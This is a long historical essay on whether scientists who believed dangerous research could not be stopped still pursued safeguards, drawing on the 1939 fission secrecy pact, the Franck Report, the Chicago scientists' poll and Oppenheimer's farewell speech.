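# Scientists who believed research could not be stopped, and what they did about safeguards

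## Believing research cannot be stopped, and the kinds of safeguard

Scientists who work on dangerous technologies have often said that the work would go ahead whatever they did. Nuclear physicists said so about the atomic bomb, and founders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said so about their own products. The inevitability belief, as used here, is the belief that a technology will arrive whatever the speaker or the speaker's field does. Safeguards are any measures meant to reduce a technology's harm, from calling off an experiment to stockpiling a vaccine. Someone who holds the belief may see no point in safeguards, or may work harder on them because people can still influence how the technology arrives.

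The historian Richard Rhodes wrote of the research that led to the atomic bomb that "to stop it you would have to stop physics." Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the bioethics institute the Hastings Center, quotes the line in The Hastings Center's *Gene Drive Technology* and applies it to gene drives, genetic elements that more than half of offspring inherit and that can therefore spread through a wild population. He argues that nobody can erase knowledge once scientists have it, and that there may be no way to stop rogue scientists. Yet he also writes that people may have to resist the pressure to go ahead, and he welcomes a National Academies study of how to regulate the technique.

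### Four different claims

"It can't be stopped" is a loose phrase. People use it for at least four claims:

- someone will make the discovery;
- my own abstention changes nothing;
- rivals will build it;
- nothing we do will affect the outcome.

Only the last is fatalism in the strict sense. A physicist could be sure that someone would split the atom and still think a treaty could keep everyone from building a bomb.

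### Whether someone will make the discovery

The best evidence for this claim comes from the sociology of science. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same discovery or invention. For example, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to railways. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes the pair's comment: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics objected that the list was vague about what counts as the same idea.

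The sociologist Robert Merton turned such lists into a theory. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He noted that nobody can say how many investigators are enough to make a solution likely within a given time, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. If funders cut the number of grants to one or a few, he warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money on duplicated research, but his reasoning applies equally to a field that wants to slow itself down.

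Lists of independent discoveries cannot show how common they are, because their compilers did not count the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* draws on something closer to a census, a shared database where structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model before they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins there. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%. Ideas that look important beforehand attract more people, however, and at 10% a year that chance falls to 12%.

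Most of the technologies that worry scientists looked important beforehand, so it is reasonable to expect that someone will develop them within decades, but much less reasonable to expect it within a few years. If a discovery has a steady 10% chance of being made each year, there is a 59% chance that nobody has made it after five years, and the average wait is ten years. People could make a lot of progress on defences or treaties in that time.

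*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's thesis on a far larger scale, with citation data from some 40 million journal articles. Li, Lin and Wu identified 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old. Where several papers had displaced the same predecessor, they counted a multiple discovery. Breakthroughs did cluster in this way, and they conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But the measure is loose, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's of the same year, yet Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. They also grant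 that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which is most of what a safeguard could influence.

Mokyr (2001) raises a deeper objection from economic history in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*. He calls the step from lists of multiples to inevitability "overly simplistic", because the lists take the background knowledge for granted. He separates three points at which history could have gone differently: whether a society learns the relevant facts about nature, whether anyone turns them into a working technique, and whether the society then adopts it. The distinction matters greatly for expensive technologies. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray reached the patent office with rival telephones within hours of each other in 1876, as (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) recounts, and neither needed government money. An atomic bomb needs industrial plant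 on a scale that only a state will finance, and the state has to decide to do so. Several laboratories could have discovered the underlying physics, but it does not follow that anyone had to fund the weapon.

### Whether one person's abstention matters

The claim that my own abstention would change nothing is about replaceability, which is how likely others are to do the same work if one person or group abstains. The claim can be true even when the technology is far from inevitable. If a laboratory has ten applicants for every post, someone else will take a post that one applicant turns down, even though a government could close the laboratory.

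In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. This is the replacement excuse, which justifies a harmful act by saying that someone else would do it anyway. According to the summary in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover held that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference to the consequences, but he doubted that such acts are as common as people suppose. Some acts that seem to make no difference have side effects that build on themselves, which he called spirals. For example, each voter who deserts a shrinking party gives the next one more reason to leave. A scientist's refusal might likewise give colleagues more reason to refuse. Glover also saw that people would excuse terrible behaviour by arguing that it made no difference.

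MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures the difference a person makes by subtracting what their replacement would have achieved. If a doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor's difference is one life a week. The same reasoning reduces the harm that a person does by taking a job in the arms or petrochemical industry. It also leaves room for safeguards to matter, since a careful scientist and a careless one may fill the same post with different results. But Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that a replacement sets off a chain of further replacements, and that a proper calculation has to follow the whole chain.

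### Whether rivals will build it

This claim is about a particular adversary, in whose hands the technology would be worse. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he expected German scientists to work on one. Fear of a rival gives a scientist a reason to get there first, unlike the chemical weapons scientist's belief that someone else would take the job.

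Whether a rival will continue may also depend on what the other side does, because both may be working out of the same fear. If each side would stop only if the other did, unilateral restraint would fail, but a verified agreement might succeed. Someone convinced that rivals will build a weapon can therefore consistently campaign for international control of the technology by an authority with powers over every state.

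### Whether effort affects the outcome

*The Oxford Companion to Philosophy*, as quoted in Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), defines fatalism as the belief that there is no point in deliberating or acting, since the future "will be the same no matter what we do". A fatalist about a technology believes that effort will not change how it turns out. Ancient critics of the Stoics drew the conclusion that acting is pointless in what became known as the lazy argument, which Bailly sets out in *Stoicism*. The argument is that you are either fated to recover from an illness or not, and in either case calling a doctor will not change the outcome, so calling one is superfluous.

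The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the patient might recover because of the doctor, in which case the doctor's involvement is fated along with the recovery. Similarly, even if a pathogen experiment is certain to happen, whether the pathogen escapes may depend on the walls of the laboratory. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, finds the view that choice has no influence on events "barely coherent" on its face and suggests that it may express resigned acceptance. If so, fatalism among scientists would show up more in their inaction than in their arguments.

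### The kinds of safeguard

Safeguards fall into five broad kinds.

| Kind | How it reduces harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | People refrain from the work, delay it or pause it | The moratorium (an agreed halt, usually temporary) that molecular biologists called for in 1974 on some gene-splicing experiments |
| Secrecy | Researchers keep results from people who might misuse them | Physicists' attempts in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission results out of the journals |
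| Containment | Physical or biological barriers let risky work proceed with less chance of escape | Sealed laboratories with filtered air for the most dangerous viruses |
| Oversight | A body other than the researchers reviews, licenses or inspects the work | The United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy |
| Defence | Those at risk prepare to withstand the technology | National stockpiles of smallpox vaccine |

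Restraint and secrecy mainly affect whether and when a technology arrives, so someone who thinks it is coming anyway will expect them to delay it at best. Containment and defence are meant for research that goes ahead, or for what it produces, so believing that research cannot be stopped is no reason to neglect them. Oversight can serve either purpose, since an inspectorate may forbid work or permit it under conditions.

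### Three predictions

What the belief does to effort is an empirical question, and there are three rival answers.

*Resignation* is the prediction that believing research cannot be stopped makes scientists put less effort into safeguards. Believers would then do less than their colleagues about every kind of safeguard, including those that are useful only if the technology is developed.

*Redirection* is the prediction that scientists who believe research cannot be stopped will shift their effort from stopping it to controlling it. They would be unenthusiastic about a moratorium but eager for containment, inspection or defence. A critic who looked only at their opposition to the moratorium would wrongly conclude that they were resigned.

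According to the *rationalisation* explanation, people commit themselves to the work out of curiosity, ambition or patriotism and afterwards come to believe that it would have happened anyway. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, described something close to this in a remark that Callahan quotes. He said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about it once it has worked. According to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, people mostly say "somebody else will" when they stand to lose by holding back, and psychologists have since tested this excuse in the laboratory. If the rationalisation explanation is right, a correlation between the belief and weak safeguards would not show that the belief weakened them, because a prior commitment to the work could have produced both.

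*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) provides some evidence that believing research cannot be stopped does not dictate a single response. It compares three schools of thought about AI. In its account, all three present the technology's path as settled, yet people worried about human extinction want centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present-day harms regard reform as futile. The comparison rests on one text per school, and the texts fit the scheme imperfectly. The extinction-minded text calls for halting AI development or regulating it strictly, and the critics' text treats AI as something people can refuse. Both positions are hard to square with a settled path. The study does document inevitability framing, which is presenting a technology's arrival as settled, whether or not the speaker believes it.

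### When taking part does less harm

Redirection often comes with an argument for joining in: since the technology is coming, careful people had better be the ones who build it. A small calculation, purely an illustration, shows what that argument requires. Set at 1 the harm that the technology would do with only the safeguards that others would add anyway. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives if you abstain, *a* the share of the harm that your safeguards avert if you take part, and *b* the share that they avert if you work from outside. Assume that the technology is certain to arrive if you take part. The expected harm is then 1 − *a* if you take part and *p*(1 − *b*) if you abstain, so taking part does less harm only if

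1 − *a* < *p*(1 − *b*).

Suppose outside work averts 5% of the harm, so *b* = 0.05. If *p* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.855, so *a* must exceed 0.145. If *p* = 0.6, it is 0.57, so *a* must exceed 0.43. The test reduces to whether you can do more good inside than outside only when arrival is certain.

The time horizon matters as much as the technology. At Clancy's rate of 10% a year for an important idea, *p* is 0.88 over twenty years, and *a* only has to exceed about 0.17. Over five years, *p* is 0.41, and *a* has to exceed 0.61.

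Taking part may also bring the technology sooner, by adding skilled people or alarming a rival, which leaves less time to prepare. If the earlier arrival adds 0.1 to the harm, the threshold at *p* = 0.9 rises from 0.145 to 0.245. Abstaining may lower *p* if colleagues also abstain. The calculation leaves out the technology's benefits, which could justify taking part on other grounds. The person who estimates *p* and *a* usually wants to do the work.

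### What to ask of each case

The historical cases have little in common except that people said the research could not be stopped, so it helps to ask the same questions of each. One is what exactly the person claimed. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was a claim about rivals and should not be classed as fatalism. An executive who tells investors that a product is inevitable may be trying to persuade them, in which case private letters or minutes are better evidence of the executive's beliefs than the speech.

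If a scientist said, before committing to the work, that research could not be stopped, that belief could have influenced the decision. If the claim first appears in a memoir, it is what we would expect from someone rationalising the decision afterwards, though memoirists sometimes report their earlier views accurately.

Which safeguard followed, did the person praise it, support it publicly or carry it out, and what did they give up for it? Signing an open letter takes a few minutes, but pausing one's own experiments can mean losing a discovery to somebody else. Scientists know this risk well. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that Clancy describes, 63% said that a competitor had beaten them to a result at least once. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who finished second usually still published, and received about 20% fewer citations. Those scientists had completed their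 work before they learned that they had lost the race, so someone who stops halfway, and alone, should expect to lose more.

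## Fission research and the failed secrecy pact of 1939

In the spring of 1939, a handful of physicists tried to keep a measurement of nuclear fission out of the journals. Chemists in Germany had discovered a few months earlier that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron strikes it, releasing a great deal of energy. Leo Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on how many neutrons fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, replied that it was too late.

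The number of neutrons released per fission mattered because neutrons also trigger fission. If each fission releases *n* neutrons, and a fraction *f* of them split other nuclei, each round of fissions is *nf* times as large as the one before. The reaction keeps going only if *nf* is at least 1. In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University put *n* at about two, so half the neutrons would have to split another nucleus, although many would escape or be absorbed without causing fission. A month later the Paris team put *n* between three and four. At 3.5, 29% would be enough. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history of the affair based on the participants' papers and on interviews, gives the true figure as about 2.5.

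### Szilard's appeal

Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. He expected people to think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

When Leo Szilard raised secrecy again in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi opposed secrecy because he thought publication was basic to scientific morality and doubted there was much to fear, not because he thought a bomb was inevitable.

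Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that a few physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, that they had decided nothing, and that he would cable if they did. He later remembered the letter as a plea for secrecy, which is stronger than what their surviving correspondence shows. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the Paris team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

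The Columbia physicists had also detected the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority. When he heard about the French paper, he concluded there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to withhold his results, because otherwise the Americans could read them without publishing their own.

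### The wider pact

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Szilard's, cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would help protect their claims to have made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

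The proposed pact won support quickly. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised to help, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that physicists could keep anything important from military experts, but he agreed to take part and drafted instructions for his own institute. "We knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try," Weisskopf told Weart.

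Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski answered around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Science Service, an American news agency, had already told the press about work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless. Roberts had found delayed neutrons, which come out seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. His group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he favored publishing immediately.

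He explained himself in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he understood Szilard's reasons, but that others besides the people Szilard had warned were working on the question, and that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained what fission could mean for energy. He accepted the idea of an agreement, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the problem.

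By then the pact had collapsed. Szilard had cabled Joliot that Columbia, now that it had his answer, would publish the papers it had been holding. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris team's estimate of three to four neutrons. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, then wrote to the German education ministry, and two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. By 29 April an official conference had decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. The Paris paper also prompted British scientists to alert their government, which began asking about Belgian uranium within days.

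### The second attempt

In July Szilard told Joliot that "the really dangerous questions" had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish a second line of defence. That summer he also drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, and Szilard asked its chairman for secrecy as well as support. He proposed a fund to compensate young physicists for losing the chance to make a name by publishing.

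His two aims sometimes conflicted. In February 1940 he finished a paper calculating that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to delay printing it. But the government was doing very little, so he threatened to publish the paper unless officials asked him not to and took some action. He got a meeting, but the only result on secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

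According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee at a National Research Council meeting in April 1940. By June he was writing to journal editors on his own initiative. He proposed that authors submit fission papers to his committee, which would send the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France. In *Gregory Breit*, an interview with Weart (1975), Breit recalled that he had left Szilard off the committee because some people were prejudiced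 against Szilard.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot itself be used as bomb material. Turner reasoned that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element that could undergo fission. That element, plutonium, was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was already under way. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, of the first step in the process Turner had described. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit, but under a voluntary scheme physicists were unlikely to withhold a paper if they did not know it was dangerous.

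### Did withholding the graphite figure matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, an encouragingly low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret.

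The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German industrial graphite in Heidelberg. They measured carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns, just under the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the highest value that could work. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thought the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

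Park, Herzele and Koeth reexamined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) and disagree. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939, so the Germans already had a low figure to compare with Bothe's. Bothe's result was too high partly because he used the wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as Fermi also did, and partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The army acknowledged his finding in its February 1942 review but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were short of coke of any kind.

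The Americans also remained undecided after Fermi's measurement. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns, and they kept considering heavy water until they came across an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania.

The later study has the better evidence, though a measurement by Fermi would have been more convincing than a prediction by Heisenberg. If Bothe had seen that measurement, he might have blamed his sample instead of carbon, and the Germans might have started looking for purer graphite a year before the army's review, though they would probably have struggled to find any. Keeping the figure secret took little effort and was sensible given what Szilard knew, but it probably did not decide which moderator Germany used.

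### Flerov and the empty journals

The censorship also gave Soviet physicists a clue that the West was working on a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project. This account comes from Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had a personal reason to notice the silence, because he and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and the Americans had not responded. Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's scientific director, later said in a remark quoted by Ptak that this lack of response helped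 convince the Soviets.

The gap in publication was visible to the public. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

Stalin had reasons besides Flerov's letter to begin a small programme around the end of 1942. An archivist's note to a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, attributes the programme to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports. Flerov could infer from the missing articles only that a project existed. Soviet scientists had been able to learn the physics from what Western journals printed before the censorship began. In February 1941 Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already argued for military work on atomic energy, citing research papers mostly published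 abroad.

### Was it too late?

Joliot was right that the general idea was already public. Newspapers had been writing about fission since January, and *Science News Letter* connected it with explosives on 11 February. But the number of neutrons was still unpublished when he refused, and his team's estimate of it prompted the German letters. He was also wrong about the competition, at least in the short run. Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment when the Paris team first detected the neutrons, and by the time Joliot refused, Columbia was offering to wait.

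A pact would not have held for ever. Once the neutron figures were in print, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out within about ten months, without publishing the result, that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator. German physicists could also have counted the neutrons themselves, because the March paper had already reported that fission released some. But the pact only had to last until September, when war broke out and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway. Five months of silence in the spring and summer of 1939 might have delayed the German programme by about as long, though it might have delayed the British one too.

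Joliot's belief was partly self-fulfilling, since his refusal prompted Columbia to publish and his next paper revealed the number of neutrons released per fission. But Columbia also had other reasons to publish. Fermi had wanted to since the first French paper, and Pegram was acting partly on a mistake by Rabi, who had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

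Joliot wrote in April 1939 that the press coverage and the other laboratories were his only reasons for rejecting the pact. His team later remembered that he also believed in open science, that they were afraid others would overtake them, and that they needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. The self-interested motives probably did matter, since the team had little reason to invent them. Joliot said that an agreement had to include every laboratory, but he did not offer to help recruit them. Bohr and Weisskopf joined the pact even though they were just as doubtful that secrecy would work.

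Szilard feared a German bomb, so he wanted to slow the Germans down and to build the bomb before they did. Others who shared his fear pursued only the second aim. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, whom Badash and colleagues quote, wrote on the eve of the war that people could not be trusted with such a weapon, but that America had to make it before Germany did because every large laboratory would reach the same results. "There is no ethical problem," he concluded. Szilard thought there was one, and he was still acting on that belief in 1945, when he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms.

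## The atomic bomb and the case for international control

By 1945 most of the scientists arguing about the atomic bomb assumed that the United States could not keep it to itself for long. Some therefore campaigned for international control, while others went on building the weapon and left the politics to the government.

### Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, had progressed. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr thought building a bomb, which took an immense effort in 1943, would be easier for another country in 1953 or 1963. Bohr was also sure that the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union would not survive the peace as things stood. He therefore expected an arms race, and he wanted to prevent it.

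Bohr set out his case in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He wanted the countries fighting Germany to consult one another before anyone used the weapon, because working together against a common danger might create trust on other matters. In March 1945 he added that control would require every country to have full access to scientific discoveries and to open its major industrial and military plants to international control. A standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the rules as the technology developed.

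According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr put his concerns to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. The two leaders answered that September in a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project. They rejected the suggestion of informing "the world", though Bohr had proposed consultations among allies. They also insisted on the utmost secrecy and ordered enquiries into his activities.

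Less than two weeks later, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, reached a conclusion much like Bohr's. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreement could protect against secret research and surprise attack.

Telling Stalin about the project in 1944 would have given away little, because his spies had already reported on it and he had begun a small programme of his own. It is much more doubtful that he would have opened Soviet industry to foreigners in return. Still, Bohr, Bush and Conant wanted an agreement on international control because they expected secrecy to fail, but Roosevelt and Churchill turned the idea down and relied on secrecy.

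### Rotblat leaves

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, Bohr used to visit the physicist Joseph Rotblat to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw. Rotblat, a Pole who had come with the British team, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

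Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat wondered why others had stayed, since many had also joined because of Germany. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, written about forty years later, he says the reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. According to CERN Courier, Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, told the BBC much later that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

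None of the scientists on Rotblat's list stayed on the bomb project because they thought someone else would do the work anyway. Someone else probably would have done it in most cases, including Rotblat's, since his departure did not stop the project. But security officers also limited the influence of his example by forbidding him to discuss his reasons with anyone, and he agreed to tell people that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jonathan Glover's idea of spirals suggests that a refusal gives colleagues more reason to refuse, but this can happen only if they know about the refusal.

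### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group advising the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, who had worked on reactors and plutonium, soon heard the news. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group led by the physicist James Franck then formed a seven-member committee to study the question. Its members included Leo Szilard, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of its report.

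*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first argued that secrecy would not keep other countries from building atomic bombs. British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. After the war, the project's own staff would scatter to universities and continue related research. Buying up the world's uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some.

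The committee did not think the United States could be safe simply by staying ahead. A country with fewer bombs could still destroy American cities in a surprise attack, and might be more tempted to try one if it feared it was falling behind. The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

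If neither secrecy nor a lead could protect the United States, the committee could think of only two effective alternatives. The country could seek an international agreement, or it could disperse its cities and industries, which the committee admitted would be staggeringly difficult. The committee believed other countries would dread nuclear war as much as Americans did, so it saw lack of trust as the main obstacle to an agreement. A country that secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it on a city would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

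Franck and colleagues also argued for restraint in case they were wrong about the chances of an agreement. "If this race is inevitable," they wrote, the United States should delay its start as long as possible. They expected new production methods to provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the government should keep other countries guessing whether a bomb would work at all, which meant not even demonstrating one.

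This fallback was the weaker part of the case. It depended on the government keeping the bomb's success secret for longer than the committee thought it could keep its other secrets, and the committee conceded that leaks might start the race anyway. The Soviet programme had also begun well before 1945. But as David Holloway shows in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin turned it into a crash programme in August of that year, which fits the committee's prediction that the race would begin in earnest once the United States had revealed the weapon.

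### What the Chicago scientists wanted

In July Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to poll the scientists. The section chiefs showed them five options, and each scientist put the number of the one closest to their own view in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

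| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
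| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

People can read these figures in opposite ways. Some 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed full use in the end. The most popular option was the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base with people in it. Daniels did not ask the scientists whether they thought other countries would soon have the bomb, so we cannot tell from the poll whether those who thought so were more cautious. The poll does show that hardly anyone in the laboratory still trusted in secrecy.

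Seventy people at the laboratory signed Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which was closer to the majority view than its reputation suggests. Szilard asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. He argued that America's lead obliged it to show restraint, and that a country that set the precedent of using atomic bombs might bear responsibility for an era of devastation. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

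### Teller and Oppenheimer

Szilard also sent his petition to Los Alamos, where Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist, refused to support it. "I decided to do nothing," Teller told him in early July. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he gave two main reasons. He saw no chance of outlawing any particular weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely countries would use it in a real war, and "no agreements will help". He also thought scientists were not entitled to a say in the bomb's use just because they happened to have invented it.

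This comes close to resignation, but Teller thought humanity had a slim chance of survival if it could get rid of war itself. He thought people might try if they knew what another war would be like, so he wanted the government to lift the secrecy as soon as the military situation allowed. He thought that to convince people, "actual combat use might even be the best thing". Franck's committee thought that using the bomb would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, whereas Teller expected nothing from agreements and hoped that using it would frighten people into giving up war. This disagreement did not depend on how fast they expected other countries to catch up.

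Teller was unusually frank about having joined the work because the problems interested him. He did not claim that it was his duty or that others would have done it if he had not. He wrote that he would quit rather than protest if Szilard's moral objections convinced him, but he did not quit or protest.

Oppenheimer said more strongly than Teller did that research could not be stopped, and then argued for international control. On 2 November 1945, just after resigning as director of Los Alamos, he spoke to its scientists. In *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945), he listed reasons people had given for building the bomb, including fear of Germany, curiosity and the hope that the United States would handle it better than other countries. He thought there was some truth in all of them, but said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity": "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such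 a ..."

Later in the same speech he offered four proposals:

- treat any agreement as temporary, and revise it within a year or two;
- create a joint atomic energy commission that would develop peaceful uses without needing the approval of heads of state;
- set up machinery that more or less forces countries to exchange scientists and students;
- make no bombs.

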